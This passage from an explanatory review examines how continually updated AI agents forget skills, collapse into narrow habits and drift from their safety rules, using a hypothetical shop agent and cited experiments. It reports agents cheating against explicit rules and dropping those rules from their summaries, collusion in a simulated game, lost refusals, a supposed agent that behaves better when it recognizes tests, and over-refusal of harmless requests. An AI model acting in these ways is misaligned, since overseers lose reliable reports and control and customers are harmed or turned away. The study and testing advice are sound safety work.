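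Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild software under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet, and these rules also disappeared from the agents' summaries. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary built on the last and nothing restored a missing rule. This happened even though the agents had been explicitly told to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

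These omissions can't have caused agents to start cheating, since the cheating began before the first summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead cause the omissions, because an agent that is cheating may have little incentive to restate the rule it is breaking.

### Gradual and sudden change

Shao and colleagues contrast the steady decline in the self-trained models with the sudden change in the customer-service agent. This difference is reasonable to expect. A training step usually changes the weights only slightly, so its effect on refusals should build up over many steps, while a new memory can affect the agent's next decision.

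The service agent's prompt included a success rate for each kind of action, so a single event can easily cause a jump. This is most dangerous when the agent has little experience of the action. Suppose an agent has explained the shop's policy 50 times and received a high rating 30 times, a success rate of 60%, but has never given a refund. If its first refund earns a high rating, refunds will have a success rate of 100% and become the most successful action on record. If it had already given 20 refunds with eight successes, one more success would only raise the rate from 40% to 43%.

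The measurements exaggerate the contrast, however. The smoothed curve for the self-trained models would make any sudden drop look more gradual. Each test of the service agent used only ten requests, so its measured rate could move only in steps of ten percentage points. The sudden change also comes from a single simulated history, and in another run the agent might have changed earlier, later or not at all.

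Han and colleagues describe their results as "tipping". The term suits the collusion game, where success above a threshold encourages more agents to join, but it suits the maths experiment less well. They write that the Qwen models' use of programs fell most between the second and third easy problems, but their figures show larger falls earlier. With GRPO, use fell by 15.9 points after the first easy problem and by 5.7 between the second and third. This looks more like a rapid decline that slows than a switch from one state to another.

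A single summary can remove a rule, and the risk grows with repeated summarizing. In one of Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

### From simulations to real use

Most of these results come from agents that served no real customers. Shao and colleagues used real self-trained models but tested them on prepared requests, and language models played the customers in the refund simulation. The collusion experiment used only imaginary capital. In Chen's trials, software checked the agents' commands for rule violations but never ran them.

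Chen repeated the test with software that developers use to build agents, which brought it closer to deployed systems. With DeepSeek, violations reached 65% in an agent built with LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summarizer, and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages and therefore always drops an old rule. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The tasks were still artificial, and a developer could have chosen settings that preserved the rules.

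Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries preserved 81% of the 269 constraints the users had given, or about 75% according to a second judging model. In an artificial test by Wang and colleagues, which Salle and colleagues cite, only about 17% of users' constraints survived. That test used mostly open models with shorter context limits and cut their histories at 100,000 tokens, so the gap can't be attributed to real use alone. But it does show why a rate from a simulation isn't a reliable forecast for a deployed agent. Salle and colleagues measured only which instructions the summaries omitted, not how often the agents then broke them.

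## How the four failures affect one another and how to tell them apart

Most experiments examine one failure at a time, but an agent can have several at once, and one can lead to another. Suppose the shop starts selling sofas and its agent answers questions about them badly. The developer trains the agent on its own conversations about sofas. The agent gets better at sofas, but worse at gift cards and more likely to give out other customers' addresses. The replies it gives now will be part of next month's training data.

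### How one failure leads to another

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shift prompts adaptation | True by design, since developers build adaptive agents to respond to change |
| Adaptation causes forgetting | Shown in many experiments |
| Forgetting weakens refusals | Shown in fine-tuned models, but doesn't explain every lost refusal |
| Shift tips self-training into collapse | Shown in one set of experiments |
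| Self-training narrows the next round's data | Shown for models trained on their own text, conjectured for deployed agents |
| Drifting conduct changes who contacts the agent | Conjectured |

The first two links appeared together in Fallah and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3-8B adapted to a changing attacker and got worse at earlier scenarios. A single round of training can cause most of the loss in earlier abilities. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a Qwen3 model lost 32.5 percentage points on school maths problems during the one stage that trained it on medical questions.

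Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested whether a model can forget its safety training in the same way. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned copies of it on harmless data. The model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

If this is forgetting, methods that prevent forgetting should reduce it. Replaying 250 safety examples during the maths training cut harmful answers to 0.5%, but replay also reteaches the model to refuse. Learning without forgetting is better evidence because it uses no safety examples. It only keeps the model's internal representations of the maths problems close to what they were before, and it cut harmful answers to 2.7%. EWC reduced them much less, to 44.8%.

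*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on harmless reasoning problems, reason their way into complying with harmful requests. This failure differs from forgetting how to refuse because it depends on the reasoning that precedes the answer. It accounts for only part of the safety failures in the models tested.

The last two links in the table are plausible for a shop. An agent that has stopped offering a remedy can't relearn it from its logs, and lenient refunds may attract fraudsters.

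### A diagnosis of the shop agent

Suppose the developer has kept the first version of the agent and has two tests of 200 requests each. One covers old tasks, such as mugs and gift cards, and the other covers sofas.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 90% | 70% |
| Adapted version | 74% | 78% |

The first version hasn't changed, so the shift caused the 20-point gap between its scores. Adaptation recovered 8 of those points (78 − 70), and forgetting lowered the score on the old tasks by 16 points (90 − 74).

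The figure of 20 assumes that the two tests are equally hard. If experienced staff score 95% on the old tasks and 85% on the new ones, about half of the gap may reflect harder requests. The other two figures don't need this assumption, because each compares two versions on the same test. The developer should also run both versions now instead of relying on last year's score for the first one. If the payment provider has changed its system since then, both versions may fail old tasks, and a comparison with last year's score would make the loss look like forgetting.

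With 200 requests per test, the standard error is about 3.8 points for the 16-point loss and 4.4 points for the 8-point gain. The forgetting is therefore clear, but chance could explain much of the gain.

A single overall score would hide all of this. If half of all requests concern sofas, the overall score falls from 80% to 76%. If two-thirds do, it stays at 76.7%. If four-fifths do, it rises from 74% to 77.2%. The developer could conclude that adaptation did harm, had no effect or helped, depending only on the share of requests that concern sofas.

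Collapse and alignment drift need tests of their own. Suppose these give the following results:

| Test | First version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases, such as customs disputes, resolved | 60% | 35% |
| Replies about cracked mugs: refund, replacement, store credit | 50%, 30%, 20% | 82%, 15%, 3% |
| Improper requests refused | 97% | 85% |
| Legitimate requests granted | 92% | 94% |

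If rare cases make up one request in 1,000, their 25-point fall lowers the overall score by only 0.025 points. The developer can measure the variety of replies with the effective number of approaches, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of replies that use each approach. It is 3 if the agent uses three approaches equally and 1 if it uses only one. Here it falls from 2.8 to 1.7.

These results suggest collapse but don't prove it. Learning about sofas could have overwritten the agent's knowledge of customs, and refunds may be the best answer to a cracked mug. To check, the developer can train a copy of the first version only on its own replies to old requests. This copy has no new task to learn, so if it also loses the rare cases, self-training alone can cause the loss.

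The fall in refusals suggests alignment drift, and the developer can look for its cause by undoing one change at a time. The score for each rule matters as well as the total. If 100 conduct tests cover ten rules equally, an agent that always breaks one rule and follows the other nine still scores 90%.

### Staying close to the old policy

Keeping an agent close to its old policy limits forgetting, but it can also stop the agent from learning what has changed. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with seven or eight billion weights on eight tasks in turn, including summarizing meetings, completing code and solving arithmetic problems. One method penalized the model for moving away from a teacher, a copy of the model that guides its training. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs.

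| Training method | Average score after all tasks | Backward transfer | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | 55.0 | −13.9 | 59.2 |
| Replay of the original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 | 59.7 |
| Penalty for distance from the teacher | 61.2 | −1.0 | 27.8 |
| Replay of the model's own answers, scored by the task's measure | 65.5 | −2.3 | 63.8 |
| Replay of the model's own answers, scored by its confidence | 65.1 | −2.1 | 63.6 |

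The penalty led to the least forgetting, but the model scored less than half as high as the others on meeting summaries. Backward transfer doesn't measure this failure, because a model can't forget a task it never learned. Similarly, a penalty might keep the shop agent at 90% on old tasks but leave it near 70% on sofas.

### Replaying the model's own answers

The last two rows of the table show on-policy replay, the method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose. After each task, the latest model answers stored questions from earlier tasks. A program ranks the answers and adds the best to the next task's training data, about 50 examples for every 5,000 new ones. The model already gives these answers a high probability, so learning them requires little change.

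The advantage over ordinary replay depends on how much the developer stores. With ten times as many replayed examples, replaying the original answers gave a slightly higher final average than replaying the model's own answers (66.1 against 65.9), but it still caused more forgetting (1.4 points against 0.7).

The ranking is essential. When the researchers replayed the lowest-scoring answers instead, forgetting rose to 3.5 points, worse than with the original answers. The low-scoring answers were also on-policy, so this result is better evidence that the ranking matters. The paper's abstract instead presents it as evidence that on-policy data make the method work.

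Ranking answers by the model's confidence doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can preserve confident mistakes. On one set of arithmetic problems, the model scored 59.6% with this method, 65.0% with replay of the original answers and 67.7% with its answers ranked by the task's own measure. If the shop agent confidently misapplies a gift-card rule, replaying its most confident replies will preserve the error.

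This kind of replay also trains the model on its own output, which is how model collapse starts. The experiment covered only eight tasks, too few to show what would happen after a year of nightly training, and it didn't measure how varied the model's answers were.

### Self-distillation over several tasks

In self-distillation, a model learns from a teacher, which is a copy of itself that has extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues presented it as a way to learn new skills without losing old ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested a version in *Denser ≠ Better* in which the model writes an answer and the teacher sees both that answer and a correct solution. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

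Self-distillation provides much more feedback than GRPO, which gives one reward for the whole answer. But some of self-distillation's feedback concerns habits of wording and format that are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four subjects in turn. One teacher stayed fixed, while another moved 5% of the way towards the current model at every step. The table shows the average score on ten tests.

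| After training on | GRPO | Fixed teacher | Moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Maths | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

The model trained with the fixed teacher learned maths faster than the one trained with GRPO, scoring 56.4% on competition problems after the first stage compared with 44.7%. By the end, its score had fallen to 34.4%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 57.3%.

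The model trained with the moving teacher collapsed when the answer format changed. The maths and science questions had required the final answer in a box, but the tool-use tasks required a different format. The model began to repeat the command for drawing a box endlessly. The teacher had learned the same behaviour, so it gave the command a high probability, and each update made the command more likely.

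When coding, rather than tool use, came third, the model kept most of its maths and science ability, but its tool use still fell almost to zero. This suggests that the change in format triggered the collapse and that self-training amplified it.

The comparison with GRPO is less clear because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high, and the larger steps could account for some of the extra forgetting. But both teachers used the same rate, so the rate can't explain why only the moving teacher led to total collapse.

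### The choice of teacher

The teacher can also be a different model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher gives feedback on each token. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, compared teachers for five Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained the students on about 50,000 maths problems, then tested them on maths and on seven other tests, covering areas such as general knowledge and following instructions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

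| Training | Maths | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 51.4% |
| SFT | 47.3% | 48.5% |
| RL | 45.4% | 52.1% |
| Distillation from the SFT model | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Distillation from the RL model | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Distillation from a larger model without maths training | 31.6% | 50.3% |

All three distilled students learned from their own answers, but only the one with the RL teacher learned maths without losing other abilities. On-policy data therefore don't always prevent forgetting, even though they seem to be the main reason that RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

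A teacher's general strength was a poor predictor of its student's results. Qwen3-8B without maths training scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on both groups of tests, but Qwen2.5-7B got worse on both when trained with it as the teacher. When Qwen2.5-7B instead learned from its own RL-trained version, it gained 6.2 points in maths and lost only 0.2 on the other tests.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the models' predictions. In Qwen3-8B, SFT changed predictions about twice as much as RL did on maths, but nearly 13 times as much on the other tests. Across the five models, forgetting was more consistently related to changes on the other tests than to changes on maths. This supports measuring drift on old tasks, as Luo and colleagues recommend. The study covers only one new subject and includes no safety tests, so it doesn't show how the choice of teacher affects refusals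 or the results of a long series of updates.

### Resets and safety examples

Resetting the shop agent to its first version would return it to 90% on old tasks, but also to 70% on sofas. A partial reset can keep more of what it learned. Wang and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after self-distillation on maths. The averaged model kept 80% of the gain on competition problems. It recovered 84% of the loss on graduate-level science questions, but only 27% of the loss on logic puzzles.

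The shop could also keep both versions and send only sofa requests to the adapted one. In the example, it would then get 90% on old tasks and 78% on new ones. This works only if the software can tell the requests apart, which is difficult when a customer pays for a sofa with a gift card.

A different drawback of replaying safety examples is that the model may refuse harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues also fine-tuned models on maths data in which one example in ten was harmful. With replay, the model gave harmful answers to 2.3% of harmful requests, but it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The published comparison doesn't include the model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, so replay may have preserved excessive caution instead of creating it. In either case, the shop would turn away some honest customers.

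Learning without forgetting avoided most of these refusals, leaving a rate of 3.0%. But when harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, the model trained this way gave harmful answers 55.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% with replay. The better remedy therefore depends on how much the shop can trust its training data.

Two other papers propose ways to reduce the conflict. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) selects a small number of safety examples that contain clear refusals and cover varied topics. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the original safety training so that the model's safety score falls less when later fine-tuning moves the model away from its starting policy.

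### A testing routine

Before each release, the shop's developer can run the tests from the diagnosis on the first version, the current version and the proposed one. The agent must never learn from these tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if evaluators repeatedly test a model that keeps learning, it may learn to pass the tests rather than to behave safely. The developer can avoid this by testing a copy, then deleting it and its logs and notes.

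The old-task test should include tasks that partly resemble the new ones. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-distillation did the most harm to tasks that were moderately similar to the training subject. Very similar tasks usually improved, and very different ones mostly held steady or improved. Four of the six clearest cases involve the same science test, so the pattern may not be general. It would still make sense for the shop to test exchanges of other bulky goods after training on sofas.

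The developer also needs to store real conversations separately from the tests, with a minimum number for each kind of request. The developer can use the staff replies in this store for replay and to guard against model collapse.

Each saved version of the agent should contain its weights, notes, skills and workflow. If the developer restores only the weights, the agent will still follow any bad precedents in its notes. A record of the data and rewards behind each update, like the update logs the Oxford initiative proposes, helps the developer decide which version to restore.

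### What the routine would miss

Test noise can hide slow changes. Suppose each nightly update lowers the score on old tasks by 0.2 points. With 1,000 test requests and a score near 90%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 1.3 points, so comparing each version with the previous night's would almost never reveal the loss. Detecting it reliably in one night would take about 180,000 requests. Comparing each version with the first release would reveal it after about two weeks, when the total loss reaches two standard errors.

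Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the developer runs 20 independent tests a night, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm on 64% of nights. Repeating a failed test with new requests will show whether the loss is real.

Rare misconduct is harder to rule out. If an agent passes all 200 conduct tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, 1,000 similar requests a month would lead to about 15 violations. An agent might also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them, though the Oxford initiative presents this only as a hypothetical scenario. Tests would be harder to recognize if they looked like real requests and were mixed into ordinary traffic.

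The initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update. This might reveal damage before the agent's behaviour changes. But current methods for finding these mechanisms assume a fixed model, and no tools yet exist for tracking the mechanisms through continual updates.

Tests become outdated too. Whenever the developer corrects the expected answers to match a new rule, the developer needs to retest the saved versions, because their old scores are no longer comparable. The saved versions are also out of date, so an agent restored from last spring will apply last spring's return window until someone gives it the new one.
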